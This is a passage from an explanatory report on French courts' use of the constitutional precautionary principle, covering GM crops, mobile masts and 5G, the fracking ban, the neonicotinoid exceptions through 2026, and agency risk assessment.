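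Activists stopped the research at Colmar in 2010, and judges acquitted them four years later. The Court of Cassation quashed the acquittal in May 2015, less than a year after the ruling, and ordered a retrial, but the plot was already gone. Parliament also passed up an opportunity to protect field trials. The 2014 statute covers only commercial growing, according to *Rapport sur la proposition de loi* (Raoul, 2014), but the Senate rejected, by 169 votes to 161, an amendment stating expressly that supervised open-field experiments were allowed.

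### Newer techniques

Later lawsuits have concerned plants that contain no foreign gene. In mutagenesis, breeders alter a plant's own DNA, at random with chemicals or radiation, or at a chosen point with tools such as CRISPR. The 2001 directive exempts some of these plants from GMO rules, and a French decree exempted mutagenesis as a whole. Farming and environmental groups asked the prime minister to repeal the exemption and halt cultivation of herbicide-tolerant varieties, notably oilseed rape. The prime minister did not reply, which counts as a refusal under French law, and the groups went to court. The Council of State (2016) referred the case to the EU Court of Justice.

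The EU court ruled in July 2018 that plants produced by mutagenesis are GMOs, and that the exemption from the GMO directive covers only techniques with a long record of safe use. CRISPR has no such record, so gene-edited crops came under the full GMO regime. The court interpreted the directive using the EU treaty's precautionary principle, so the ruling did not depend on the French Charter.

In February 2020 the Council of State ordered the government to amend the decree. It also applied the precautionary principle to the herbicide-tolerant varieties, refusing to order a moratorium but telling the government to act on ANSES's recommendations for assessing their risks. This was a good use of the clause, because the judges required the missing assessment and left the decision about the crops open.

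The rest of the ruling did not stand. The Council of State had wanted to treat random mutagenesis of plant cells in a laboratory dish as a new technique, but the European Commission objected. In 2023 the EU court held that growing the cells in a dish was not enough to remove the exemption from the GMO rules, and that October the Council of State accepted that these plants were exempt.

The EU is now rewriting its rules for gene editing. The Commission proposed a regulation in July 2023, and negotiators for Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement in December 2025. Under the agreement, plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced would not need GMO authorisation, but their seed would still be labelled. Other edited plants would remain under GMO rules. *Pilier des droits français et européen, le principe de précaution attaqué*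 (Meshaka, 2026) reports that the text was still under discussion in May 2026. Meshaka argues that techniques dating only from 2012 cannot have the long safety record that the existing exemption depends on.

If the regulation takes effect, the 2011 ruling on MON810 suggests that Article 5 will do little to help French opponents. A French authority that tried to restore the risk assessment for exempt plants would again be adding national conditions on a matter that EU law had already settled.

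### Did Article 5 cause the block?

The MON810 case meets half of the definition of paralysis. The first ban was defensible as precaution because a committee had raised open questions and the ban was meant to be temporary. By August 2013 that defence no longer held, because the Council of State had found that the government's best evidence did not support a ban, but the government still kept the crop out.

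The definition also requires that the clause caused the bans, and the evidence for that is weak. No court upheld a ban on the strength of Article 5. The orders relied on EU emergency powers, and the statute survived because the Constitutional Council did not regard it as a precautionary measure. In *Question écrite n° 39373*, the deputy Guy Teissier listed eight other EU countries that had banned MON810, including Germany and Italy, whose constitutions do not mention the precautionary principle.

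French governments would very probably have defended the ban under the 1995 Barnier law, even without the Charter. They had been blocking new GM crops since 1999, six years before the Charter existed, and after 2005 ministers of both left and right defended the ban through three defeats in court. The clause may still have influenced politics by making a ban look like obedience to the Constitution. Teissier's question credits the Charter, along with the 2008 law, with France's effort to make GMOs safer.

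## What happened to mobile masts, 5G and smart meters?

French residents have invoked the precautionary principle in court against mobile phone masts more often than against any other technology, but operators have still built the masts. In *Le champ de bataille du principe de précaution*, the lawyer Soulier (2010) dated the campaigns against pesticides and GMOs to 2005–2007 and the wave of lawsuits against masts to 2008 and 2009. Objectors later used the same argument against Linky smart electricity meters and 5G. Ministers wanted these networks built, although they had fought to keep GM maize out of French fields.

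### The evidence on radio waves

Phones, masts and broadcast transmitters emit radiofrequency fields, which, unlike X-rays, carry too little energy to knock electrons out of atoms. Strong fields heat living tissue, which is the only harm scientists have proven, according to a 2020 report on 5G by IGAS, the French social affairs inspectorate. The International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP), an independent scientific body, bases its exposure limits on heating, with a safety margin. France and most other countries apply these limits, and the dispute is about whether exposure below them causes harm.

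In a review published in 2013, the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified radiofrequency fields as a possible carcinogen, partly because some studies had linked phone use to brain tumours. Later research has mostly weakened that link. The French agency ANSES reports in *Exposure to waves* (2025) that almost a thousand studies have appeared since its 2013 and 2016 assessments, and concludes that the evidence does not establish a causal link with cancer. It still advises moderate phone use, particularly for children, and wants to reassess effects on fertility, which several new studies have suggested.

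The WHO has yet to publish an updated position. Its last full monograph on the subject dates from 1993, according to BERENIS (2025), a Swiss federal expert group. *Health risks of radiofrequency electromagnetic fields, and the World Health Organization's programme* (Elwood and Karipidis, 2026) summarises the thirteen reviews that the WHO commissioned for the next one. The human cancer review covered 63 studies and found no increase in brain cancer among phone users. It also found no increase in leukaemia among children exposed to radio and television transmitters, the closest comparison to living near a mast. The reviewers had moderate confidence in these results, the highest grade that observational studies can reach on their scale.

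The animal evidence is more worrying. One review reported with high certainty that exposure increased two kinds of tumour in male rats. Critics replied that it stressed isolated positive results and overrated two flawed studies. In January 2026 a Japanese team that had partly repeated a large American rat experiment saw no reproducible effect on cancer, according to Microwave News. Other critics think the reviews were too reassuring. *The WHO-commissioned systematic reviews on health effects of radiofrequency radiation* (2025) points to harm to fertility and pregnancy at doses below ICNIRP's threshold, and calls for lower limits. Elwood and Karipidis both worked on the human cancer review, and Karipidis sits on ICNIRP, so both are involved in this dispute.

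This evidence is enough to justify more research. But opponents of masts have never had evidence nearly as strong as the repeated correlation between power lines and childhood leukaemia that led the Council of State to apply Article 5 in the Stop THT case.

### Precaution in planning decisions

Objectors first had to get the courts to consider the precautionary argument. Planning officials could once answer that environmental principles belonged to a separate body of law. That changed on 19 July 2010, when the Council of State applied Article 5 to building permits. A residents' association, Les Hauts de Choiseul, had asked the court to annul a mayor's permit for a mast, according to an abstract by UNEP, the UN's environment programme. The association lost because the court found no manifest error in the mayor's decision.

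In the reverse case, decided on 30 January 2012, the Council of State ruled that uncertainty alone cannot justify refusing a mast. Orange had challenged a refusal by the mayor of Noisy-le-Grand, east of Paris, who had also pointed to a school near the site. The court found no specific evidence of a risk in the file and annulled the refusal. It also rejected the mayor's alternative ground, a planning rule on public health and safety. A DREAL Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes (2014) note records that the court confirmed this position in a later Orange case. Residents and mayors could now both invoke the precautionary principle over a mast, but neither had the evidence to win.

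### Why mayors could not ban masts

Some mayors had tried general rules instead of refusing masts one at a time. In September 2006 the mayor of Saint-Denis, north of Paris, banned new masts within 100 metres of nurseries, schools and homes for elderly people until operators and the local federation of councils agreed on a charter. Bouygues Telecom, Orange and SFR sued. The ban was temporary and limited in area, like the measures Article 5 describes, but nobody had asked whether a mayor had the power to adopt such measures.

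On 26 October 2011 France's Council of State held that a mayor's general responsibility for public health does not extend to regulating mobile masts. Parliament had given the minister, the telecoms regulator Arcep and the national frequency agency ANFR full powers over where masts go and how to protect the public from their emissions. The court reasoned that protection should be uniform because the waves have the same effects everywhere, and that national bodies have expertise that local ones lack. Even if the national limits fell short of what precaution requires, it held, a mayor could not set stricter ones.

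The same day, the court ruled on mayoral orders from Les Pennes-Mirabeau, near Marseille, and Bordeaux, where every mast project had to go through a prior procedure. Moliner-Dubost (2012), in *Le maire n'est pas compétent pour réglementer l'installation d'antennes de téléphonie mobile*, explained that mayors could no longer impose minimum distances from homes or schools as a result. The law professor Van Lang (2012) subtitled a commentary, *L'exclusivité de la police spéciale des ondes électromagnétiques*, "when competence takes precedence over substance". That is a fair description, since the court did not discuss in its judgment whether masts are dangerous.

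This allocation of powers did more than any scientific finding to keep the networks growing. A mobile network needs masts in nearly every commune, and each mayor answers only to local voters, who live with the fear of a mast while everyone passing through shares the benefit of coverage. Many town halls would have had good political reasons to set their own minimum distances if they had been allowed to. Local bans can also be counterproductive, because phones transmit more strongly when reception is poor. Moving a mast away from a school can therefore increase the exposure of pupils who use phones there.

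### The civil courts

Neighbours found more sympathetic judges in the civil courts, which hear private disputes, including claims of abnormal nuisance between neighbours. On 4 February 2009 the Versailles Court of Appeal (2009) ordered Bouygues Telecom to take down a mast near Lyon and compensate the families living beside it. The company had argued that the studies cited by the first judges dealt with phones rather than masts. The appeal court accepted that nobody had proved a health risk, but held that the company could not guarantee there was none and that the families' legitimate fear was itself a nuisance.

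Opponents of the Charter had feared this expansive use of precaution. The court demanded certainty of safety from a private company, though Article 5 does not require that even of public authorities. In a written answer published by the National Assembly, the government observed that the civil judge seemed to disagree with the administrative judge.

On 14 May 2012 the Tribunal des conflits, which decides whether civil or administrative courts hear a case, settled the disagreement. It held that only administrative courts could rule on requests to stop, move or remove a mast on health grounds, because a civil judge who did so would be overriding the national authorities. Civil courts could still hear claims for compensation, as well as claims about masts that broke their permits or caused nuisances unrelated to health. Neighbours could no longer get a mast dismantled on health grounds in the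 civil courts, as they had at Versailles, and their lawsuits now failed for much the same reason as mayors' bans.

### Smart meters

France's Linky smart meters send their readings along the electricity cables. Only the concentrators in local substations use the mobile network, and a minister compared their emissions to those of a mobile phone in a published answer to the National Assembly. Campaigners still challenged the national rules for the meters as a breach of the precautionary principle. The Council of State rejected the challenge on 20 March 2013 because the emissions were within both the French limits and those the WHO accepts.

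Local councils then took up the opposition to smart meters. In June 2016 the council of Cast, a commune in Brittany, asked for a moratorium until the results of a study under the health ministry's authority were available, and the mayor suspended installation. The grid company Enedis sued. The Council of State (2019) extended its reasoning on masts to meters, so the lower court had not needed to answer the commune's health argument. The commune also did not own the meters, because it had transferred its powers over electricity distribution to a body covering the whole department.

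Cast had asked for a pause pending research, which is close to the wording of Article 5. A national authority could have ordered one, at least if there had been specific evidence of a risk.

### 5G

In February 2020 two associations, PRIARTEM and Agir pour l'environnement, asked the Council of State to suspend the rules for awarding 5G frequencies, relying on Article 5 and the EU treaty's precautionary principle. In *Association Priartem et autre* (2020), the urgent applications judge refused on 5 March without considering either argument. The judge reasoned that any harm could arise only after the award, then due that summer, and that the court could decide the case before then. The court ruled against the associations on 31 December, seven weeks after Arcep had licensed the four operators.

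The Council of State decided a further round of cases on 6 October 2021. A 2018 EU directive required member states to open the main 5G band by the end of 2020, so the objectors had to challenge the directive. The court tested it against the EU precautionary principle, which allows restrictions when studies are inconclusive but real harm remains probable. It acknowledged the uncertainties and the lack of scientific consensus, but held that precaution required only compliance with the existing exposure limits, much as Brazil's supreme court had for power lines in 2016. One group had asked the judges to halt the spectrum awards until all uncertainty about health was resolved, which no version of the principle requires. Arcep said the decision was consistent with that of December 2020.

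Other legal grounds worked better against radio technology. In *5G* (2021), the Council of State upheld a requirement that operators obtain authorisation before using 5G equipment, because of the risk of espionage and sabotage. The same two associations finally won a case in April 2022, when the Council of State (2022) annulled the frequency licence of the satellite internet company Starlink because Arcep had not consulted the public first. Arcep held a consultation and licensed Starlink again two months later.

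### What precaution did produce

France set its exposure limits in a decree of May 2002, three years before the Charter, and copied them from a 1999 EU recommendation. The decree also obliges operators to show, on request, that exposure in schools, nurseries and care facilities within 100 metres of a mast is as low as possible without harming the service. The Saint-Denis ban used the same radius. ANFR can send accredited bodies to take measurements on site.

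Parliament added more rules in a law of 9 February 2015 on "sobriety, transparency, information and consultation". Operators must send the mayor a file on each planned mast, and the mayor can ask for a simulation of the exposure it will cause. For example, a file that Orange (2026) sent to the town hall in Caen gives the reasons for the mast, the technical data, the permits and timetable, and official documents on the subject, and includes a promise to respect the limits. ANFR must identify places where exposure is well above the national norm, and operators must then reduce it where that is technically possible. The law also bans Wi-Fi in nursery rooms for children under three.

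The 2015 law is probably the best example in this field of proportionate measures against an uncertain harm, but Parliament could have passed it without Article 5, and no court ordered it to. Some requirements have since loosened. In *Installation des antennes relais*, the deputy Portarrieu relayed environmental associations' complaints that a December 2018 decree had simplified planning procedures for masts.

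France awarded 5G licences before its health agency, ANSES, had published its scientific assessment. When the government published the award rules, ANSES did not expect to finish the assessment before 2021, as campaigners complained in Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Des voix s'élèvent contre la 5G*. The agency published its first report in April 2021, five months after the licences. After considering more than 200 contributions from the public and new measurements near 5G masts, it concluded in 2022 that new health risks were "improbable" on the frequencies already in use, according to The Connexion's *5G antennas in France do not present risk to health, agency confirms*. It acknowledged that some frequencies still lacked studies.

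Before the auction, the government had only a rapid report that its inspectors prepared over the summer of 2020. The inspectors found that foreign health agencies considered harm from 5G unproven below the limits, and the auction excluded the least studied band, around 26 GHz. Those are reasonable grounds for going ahead, but Article 5 requires authorities to assess the risk, and the full assessment could no longer influence the award.

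### Did France fall behind?

France launched 5G later than most comparable countries, but only by months. Of the 26 comparable countries in the inspectors' study, 21 had launched it by September 2020, according to Orange's *French government's report on the deployment of 5G*. Arcep issued the French licences on 12 November, within the EU deadline. A minister told the National Assembly that the pandemic had pushed the award back by more than three months. No court had delayed it, and the minister was more worried that operators would sue over a postponement. There is no sign that older networks were held back either. ANSES reports that 98 per cent of people aged twelve and over have a mobile phone, and Enedis has fitted Linky smart meters in about nine homes in ten.

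### The residents' objection

Residents complain that national control took away their say as well as the mayor's veto. In September 2020 about seventy elected officials called for a decentralised democratic debate on 5G and wrongly claimed that the government had consulted nobody. Arcep and the government had held three public consultations between October 2018 and December 2019. But the law required such consultations only for measures that affect a market or users' interests, and the last one, on the award rules, lasted two weeks. The consultations gave someone worried about a mast opposite a school little to respond to.

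Defenders of the system reply that people's exposure should not depend on which mayor they elected, and that the hazard, if there is one, is the same in every town. Jacques Pélissard, then president of the national mayors' association, was glad that the courts had confined precaution to the state. Lherminier (2023), in *Antennes relais*, explains how mayors can still use their ordinary planning powers to refuse a mast that damages its surroundings, taking into account a site's beauty and its historical and cultural value. They would need specific scientific evidence to refuse a mast because it is dangerous.

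The reply is convincing about who should set exposure limits, since a town hall cannot weigh rat studies against cancer registries, but it is weaker on participation. The 2015 law gives residents information, but neither they nor the mayor can insist on a different site for health reasons, even if an equally good one exists nearby. Central control also leaves residents dependent on how open the central agencies are. According to a question published by the National Assembly, the campaign group Alerte Phonegate accuses ANFR of releasing many reports on phones that exceeded the limits only after repeated requests, and in the case of the iPhone 12 after more than three and a half years.

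## Can the clause stop Parliament from banning or permitting a technology?

The Constitutional Council accepted in 2008 that it must check whether Parliament respects Article 5, but it has never struck down a statute for breaching it. Two long disputes tested the clause from opposite sides. In the shale gas dispute, an energy company argued unsuccessfully that a permanent ban was too strict to count as precaution. In the other, members of Parliament argued that new laws let farmers use neonicotinoid insecticides too freely. They won in 2025, but the Council based its ruling on Article 1, the right to live in a balanced environment that respects health.

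### The ban on fracking

Shale gas is methane trapped in rock too dense for the gas to flow to a well on its own. Companies extract it by hydraulic fracturing, or fracking. They drill 2,500 to 3,000 metres down, often continue sideways for another one or two kilometres, and pump in water, sand and chemicals under high pressure. The water cracks the rock and the sand keeps the cracks open.

According to the Constitutional Council's official commentary on the fracking ruling, *Commentaire Décision n° 2013-346 QPC du 11 octobre 2013* (2013), critics objected that a production well can need 10,000 to 20,000 cubic metres of water, that the chemicals or the gas may contaminate groundwater, and that the operation can set off earth tremors. Estimates gave France about 5,000 billion cubic metres of recoverable shale gas, more than any other European country except Poland, and a tenth of that would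 cover at least ten years of French consumption. Operators had used fracking in France since the mid-1980s, including 15 times on conventional wells in the Paris basin between 2002 and 2010.

In March 2010 ministers granted exploration permits in southern France to Schuepbach Energy and to a partnership between Total and Devon Energy. After a public controversy, the prime minister imposed a moratorium on 11 March 2011. Deputies introduced a bill on 31 March without waiting for reports from an expert and a National Assembly fact-finding mission. The expert recommended reforms without opposing extraction in principle, while the mission, which reported on 8 June, proposed a ban on fracking. Parliament adopted the bill under an accelerated procedure on 30 June, and nobody referred it to the Constitutional Council before promulgation.

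The law banned fracking for oil and gas throughout the country and gave permit holders two months to declare which techniques they used or planned to use. Kosciusko-Morizet, then environment minister, defended this indirect method on the grounds that the permits did not specify a technique, so revoking them outright would have risked lawsuits. Ministers revoked three permits, two of them Schuepbach's. The 61 other holders declared no plans to frack. The deputies who led the fact-finding mission remarked that such holders would have permits they could not use, since no other method of extracting shale gas was profitable.

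Parliament did leave some room for research. The law set up a commission to evaluate extraction techniques and required the government to report every year on progress and on the conditions for purely scientific experiments. Some lawyers concluded that experiments remained legal.

### Why a permanent ban escapes Article 5

Schuepbach sued over its revoked permits, and in 2013 the Constitutional Council dismissed its Article 5 argument as inoperative. According to the commentary, the argument failed because the ban was permanent, so Parliament had not adopted it under the precautionary principle.

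Article 5 calls for provisional measures. The company, Schuepbach, read "provisional" as a limit on what Parliament may do about an uncertain risk. The Council read it as a description of the measures the clause covers, so a permanent measure falls outside the clause and need not meet its conditions.

The Council's reading fits the text better. Article 5 imposes a duty to act and does not forbid stricter action on other grounds. The 2011 law also cited the Charter as a whole and the principle of prevention, without mentioning precaution. If Article 5 limited how strict environmental laws could be, companies could use a clause written to protect the environment to overturn those laws.

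But this reading has the same awkward effect as the later ruling on GM maize. The prime minister's moratorium was the kind of measure Article 5 describes, so the government would have had to keep it proportionate and have the risks assessed. Parliament escaped both requirements by replacing it with a permanent ban.

The Constitutional Council did review whether the fracking ban was proportionate, but under the freedom of enterprise, which it derives from the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man. It acknowledged that the ban was "general and absolute" and ended fracking even in conventional wells, but held that, given knowledge and techniques at the time, the restriction was not disproportionate to the aim of protecting the environment. It accepted that Parliament could leave geothermal fracking legal, because geothermal operators drill fewer boreholes, in different rock, and use different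 additives. It also held that exploration permits are not property, so Schuepbach could not claim expropriation. The commentary leaves open a separate claim for compensation, which French law allows when a statute imposes an abnormal burden on a few people.

In practice, the two kinds of review differ in who must reopen the question. Under a provisional measure, the authority has to keep studying the risk and revise the measure when the evidence changes. Parliament has no duty to reconsider a permanent ban, so the ban's opponents have to reopen the question. If the Council has already upheld the ban, French procedure allows a second constitutional challenge only if circumstances have changed.

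The fracking ban does not clearly meet the definition of paralysis. Parliament took up the bill before the two reports were ready, but it had the fact-finding mission's report when it adopted the ban. The link to Article 5 is also weak. The Council held that the ban was not a precautionary measure, and political opposition to shale gas was strong enough to produce a ban without the clause. According to a ministerial answer published by the National Assembly, the president promised on 14 July 2013, three months before the ruling, that nobody would explore for shale gas while he held office.

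### Neonicotinoids and the first exception

The complaint to the Constitutional Council over shale gas was that the law protected the environment too much, while the complaint over neonicotinoids was that it protected the environment too little. These insecticides, on the market since the 1990s, attack the central nervous system of insects. They spread through the whole plant and can persist in the environment for years. In its advisory opinion *Proposition de loi visant à atténuer une surtransposition* (2026), the Council of State noted that many studies had shown significant harm to pollinators and farmland birds, and that the birds had begun to recover in France since farmers stopped using the chemicals.

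Parliament voted in 2016 to ban neonicotinoids from 1 September 2018, and the Constitutional Council rejected a challenge to the ban. In 2018 Parliament extended the ban to substances that work in the same way. The damage to wildlife was largely established, so the ban was mainly prevention rather than precaution. The later disputes were about how far Parliament could relax a protection it had already granted.

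| Law | What the exception covered | Constitutional Council's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | treated sugar beet seed, until 1 July 2023 | upheld |
| July 2025 (Duplomb law) | acetamiprid and similar insecticides, for any crop, with no fixed end | struck down |
| July 2026 | acetamiprid and flupyradifurone, for four farm sectors | upheld, with two reservations |

The 2020 law responded to aphids that were spreading virus yellows, a disease of sugar beet. *Loi réintroduisant les néonicotinoïdes* (Grimonprez and Bouchema, 2020) recounts that opponents in Parliament and the universities hoped the Council would strike the law down, but the Council upheld the whole text on 10 December 2020. In that decision, 2020-809 DC, the Council began to review limits on the Article 1 right for proportionality. It also held that Parliament may amend or repeal protective laws but may not deprive the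 right of its legal guarantees, a test that has governed the later cases.

The beet exception passed because it was narrow. It covered one crop and one method of application, and it expired on a fixed date while researchers looked for alternatives.

European law proved stricter than the Constitution. In 2021 and 2022 ministers allowed beet seed treated with imidacloprid and thiamethoxam, two neonicotinoids that the EU had banned outdoors. The Council of State at first found that the 2021 order breached neither the Constitution nor European law (*Temporary authorisation of neonicotinoids for sugar beet in 2021 stems from the law*). In January 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that member states cannot use emergency authorisations to get around an express EU ban, and in May the Council of State annulled both orders. Farmers had already harvested both crops by then, so the delay let them finish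 using a banned product, whereas late annulments in the maize dispute had prolonged a ban.

### The 2025 ruling

The next attempt concerned acetamiprid, the only neonicotinoid that the EU still approves. French farmers complained of unfair competition because growers elsewhere in Europe can use it. In July 2025 Parliament adopted a law, named after one of its sponsors, Senator Laurent Duplomb, allowing the government to grant exceptions to the ban by decree when agricultural production faced a serious threat. A petition against the law collected more than 2.1 million signatures on the National Assembly's website.

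Opposition deputies and senators referred the law to the Constitutional Council, invoking nearly every relevant part of the Charter: the right to a balanced environment, the duty to preserve it, prevention, precaution and sustainable development (Italy's Corte costituzionale, *Conseil constitutionnel, decisione n. 2025-891 DC del 7 agosto 2025*, 2025). They also asked the Council to recognise a new constitutional principle of non-regression, which would stop Parliament from lowering existing environmental protection.

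On 7 August 2025 the Council struck down the exception. It accepted that helping threatened crops and protecting farmers from distorted competition were legitimate aims. But Parliament had opened the exception to every farm sector, including those under no particular threat. It had not required exceptions to be temporary or to end on a set date, and it had not regulated how farmers would use the products. The Council held that, in doing so, Parliament had deprived the Article 1 right of its legal guarantees.

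That was enough to decide the case, so the Constitutional Council did not examine the other complaints, including the one based on Article 5. It also left open whether a better-drafted exception would be proportionate. The Council of State stressed in its 2026 opinion that the Constitutional Council had only found the safeguards insufficient. A National Assembly report likewise concluded that Parliament could try again with a narrower text.

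In the same decision, the Council took a milder approach to another part of the law, which presumed that certain farm reservoirs served a major public interest. It upheld the presumption on the condition that opponents can contest it in court. This kind of ruling, called a reservation of interpretation, makes a statute valid only if it is read in the way the Council states.

### The narrower exception of 2026

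Duplomb and four other senators introduced a new bill in January 2026. It specified the substances (acetamiprid and flupyradifurone) and the crops (sugar beet, cherries, apples and hazelnuts). Each exception would last one or three years and require a lack of adequate alternatives and a research plan to find some. The president of the Senate asked the Council of State for an opinion on it.

The opinion contains the fullest official discussion of how Article 5 relates to the rest of the Charter in this field. The Council of State held that both of the Charter's regimes apply to the two insecticides. Some of their effects on the environment are established, so Parliament must respect the Article 1 right and the duty of prevention. Other damage is uncertain but could be serious and irreversible, so Parliament must also satisfy Article 5.

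The evidence explains this double classification. The EU's chemicals agency classes acetamiprid as very toxic to aquatic life, which is an established hazard. Its effects on the developing nervous system are less clear. Researchers have found it in the cerebrospinal fluid of children, though regulators do not classify it as carcinogenic. The European Commission has sharply lowered the permitted reference values and begun an early review. Flupyradifurone breaks down into a very persistent chemical of the PFAS family. Greece, which assessed flupyradifurone for an early EU review, concluded that there was not yet enough evidence to assess the risk fully, and that the risk to bees was acceptable only where their exposure was negligible.

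The Council of State then found that the bill set an end date for each decree but not for the government's power to issue them. If ministers did not use that power right away, the "temporary" exception could remain available indefinitely. The Council recommended that the power lapse after three years and that each exception last one year, with the government able to renew it twice.

They also questioned coating beet seed with the insecticide, because farmers who sow coated seed use it before they know whether aphids will arrive. Beet covers about 400,000 hectares, and the severity of virus yellows varies greatly between regions and years. The government would therefore have to limit an exception to areas facing a serious threat, even if the law did not say so. Finally, the judges wanted farmers' options compared in combination, since several partly effective methods may together replace one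 insecticide. This advice to Parliament was more demanding than the same court's 2013 review of a minister's decision on a power line, when it had not required the minister to compare partial burial with the chosen precautions.

Parliament included an exception for the same two substances in an emergency farm law, which the Senate finally approved on 21 July 2026. *Le Sénat approuve le projet de loi d'urgence agricole* (David, 2026) reports that the measure caused unease even within the governing centre. The bill's rapporteur told deputies that the law itself authorised no substance and left the exceptions to ANSES (National Assembly, *Deuxième séance du lundi 20 juillet 2026*, 2026).

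In their *Contribution extérieure* (2026), Notre Affaire à Tous and other environmental associations urged the Constitutional Council to strike down the exception under Articles 1, 2 and 6 of the Charter, which suggests that campaigners now expect to win on those articles. On 14 August 2026, in decision 2026-914 DC, the Council upheld nearly all of the law, including the exception, which covers four sectors. It added two reservations. Authorities must remain able to restrict the area in which farmers use the products, and ANSES's failure to rule in time does not count as approval.

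Both conditions improve the law while adding little burden for farmers. The condition on area resembles the Council of State's advice on beet. The condition on ANSES preserves an actual assessment before the authorities decide, which Article 5 also requires. Without it, an exception could have taken effect simply because the agency lacked the scientific resources to finish on time.

### Reactions and attempts at repeal

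Farmers' unions and health organisations disagreed about the outcome of each case, but neither side said much about the precautionary clause. The Ligue contre le cancer's *Censure partielle de la loi Duplomb* (2025) welcomed the 2025 ruling and cited studies linking acetamiprid to mechanisms of cancer, such as DNA damage. Regulators have not accepted a claim that strong, and this is the sort of unresolved doubt that Article 5 was written for. The human rights league LDH (2025) called the right to a healthy environment an essential democratic achievement.

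The agriculture minister, Annie Genevard, accepted the ruling but pointed out that the Council had upheld most of the law. The FNSEA, the largest farmers' union, and the young farmers' union Jeunes Agriculteurs issued a joint statement presenting the law as the answer to the farm protests of winter 2024 and calling for its rapid promulgation (Jeunes Agriculteurs, 2025). A year later, both unions welcomed the decision on the new law (Jeunes Agriculteurs, *Loi d'urgence agricole*, 2026).

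Opponents turned back to Parliament after the 2025 ruling, when left-wing senators introduced a bill that cited both the Article 1 judgment and a statement by the national medical council. In a National Assembly report, deputies opposed to the Duplomb law accused the government of cutting Parsada, the programme that funds research into alternatives to pesticides. This matters legally as well as politically, because a temporary exception makes sense only if someone is working on a replacement for the pesticide. LCP's *Acétamipride* reported that after the 2026 decision, the left-wing party La France insoumise announced a bill to repeal the new exception and scheduled it for 29 October, the party's allotted day in the National Assembly.

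### Exports and nuclear waste

The Council has also drawn duties and powers from parts of the Charter other than Article 5. In January 2020 it ruled on a law that banned companies from making, storing or transporting in France any pesticide whose active substance the EU had refused on health or environmental grounds. The ban applied from 1 January 2022 and included products meant for export. The manufacturers' association argued that the ban would protect nobody, since foreign buyers would buy from competitors abroad.

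In its *Decision no. 2019-823 QPC of 31 January 2020* (2020), the Constitutional Council held that environmental protection is an objective of constitutional value, based on the Charter's preamble, which calls the environment the common heritage of mankind. It held that Parliament could therefore consider harm that French activities cause abroad. The Council did not require proof that the ban would reduce total pesticide use. It noted that companies had more than three years to adapt, and found no manifest imbalance between the environmental aim and the freedom of enterprise. Brameret (2020) cautions against treating this as a victory of the environment over business, since the Council balanced the two as it ordinarily does. Article 5 played no role because EU regulators had already determined that the substances were harmful.

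The decision on nuclear waste came closer to precaution. The Constitutional Council's *Commentaire Décision n° 2023-1066 QPC du 27 octobre 2023* (2023) describes a challenge by Meuse nature environnement and others to the law on storing long-lived radioactive waste deep underground. The Council read Article 1 together with the preamble's reference to future generations. It held that Parliament, when adopting measures that could seriously and lastingly harm the environment, must ensure that choices made for present needs do not compromise the ability of future generations and other peoples to meet their own needs, and must preserve their freedom of choice. The Council upheld the law, which lets later generations reconsider the project while the site operates.

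This duty covers much of what one might have expected Article 5 to cover, and its threshold is lower. The damage must be serious and lasting but need not be irreversible, and an applicant need not show that the science is uncertain. Associations were also able to raise it against a statute already in force, but nobody yet knows whether they could do the same with Article 5.

### Why the right did more than the clause

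The Council may have preferred Article 1 partly for convenience. A court that strikes down a provision on one ground usually has no need to examine the others, and the Council could reject the exception for having no limits without deciding how much doubt about acetamiprid would trigger Article 5. Article 1 also suited the facts, because the most serious damage neonicotinoids do to bees and birds was no longer in doubt.

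The wording of the two articles is another reason. Under Article 5, protective measures are provisional. Authorities restrict first and may relax the restriction once research has resolved the doubt. In the neonicotinoid cases, the Council required the permission to be temporary. Parliament could let farmers use a harmful product only where a sector was under threat, and only for a set period. Article 5 does not limit permissions in this way, so even a successful argument under it might have led to a demand for more assessment and left the open-ended exception in place.

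Under these rulings, Parliament can ban a technology without a time limit, as it did with fracking, but an exception to a ban on a product known to cause harm must be limited. The Council had also accepted the 2008 GMO law, which permitted cultivation with no end date, so the rulings do not show a general preference for bans. The Council treated neonicotinoids more strictly because there was evidence of harm and Parliament was weakening a protection it had already enacted.

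Article 1 is therefore most useful for defending an existing safeguard. It is less useful against a new technology that no statute yet regulates, because the Constitutional Council can review only the laws that Parliament passes and cannot order it to pass one. Article 5 imposes a duty to act before the damage is certain, but when Parliament does nothing, there is no statute to refer to the Council.

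## How do ministries and expert agencies apply precaution?

Article 5 does not specify which public office must start a risk assessment, how long the assessment may take, or when the authority must review the resulting measure. Ministries and agencies have settled these points separately in each field, mostly under other laws and with uneven results. France handled a suspect food additive in nearly the order Article 5 describes, but in 2025 a court found that the state had not been assessing pesticide risks properly.

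### How a file moves

A case usually starts with a warning, such as a laboratory result or a ban in a neighbouring country. A minister or an approved association can then ask ANSES for an opinion, and ANSES can also take up a question on its own initiative. A researcher with a worrying result has to persuade one of these parties, or Parliament, to act.

ANSES has about 1,400 staff and some 800 outside experts, who sit on specialised committees and must declare their interests. A committee reviews the studies and reports how strong the evidence is. Ministers then usually decide what to do. Since 2015, however, ANSES itself has granted and withdrawn pesticide authorisations, though the government can still restrict a product to protect health or the environment.

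Ministers sometimes act before the experts do. *Rapport d'information sur la mise en œuvre des conclusions du rapport d'information* (Gest and Tourtelier, 2011) describes how Belgium banned foam puzzle mats containing the chemical formamide. In December 2010 the French consumer affairs minister suspended their sale for three months, ordered immediate inspections and asked Belgium for its scientific analyses. This is compatible with precaution because the suspension was short and the minister sought evidence at the same time.

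Review is the step most likely to stall, because no general rule sets a date for it. Gest and Tourtelier suggested that authorities publish a review timetable with each measure, and a list of indicators that would prompt a new review if they changed.

### The nanomaterials register

Nanomaterials consist of particles of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. At that size a familiar chemical can behave differently and may cross barriers in the body that stop larger particles. In the late 2000s French officials did not know which companies were using nanomaterials or in what quantities.

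The government began with a national public debate from October 2009 to February 2010, but activists opposed to the technology disrupted several meetings. The research ministry later told Gest and Tourtelier that the organisers had been unable to use a wider range of methods, such as citizens' juries or invited meetings, and had probably missed much of what the public could have contributed.

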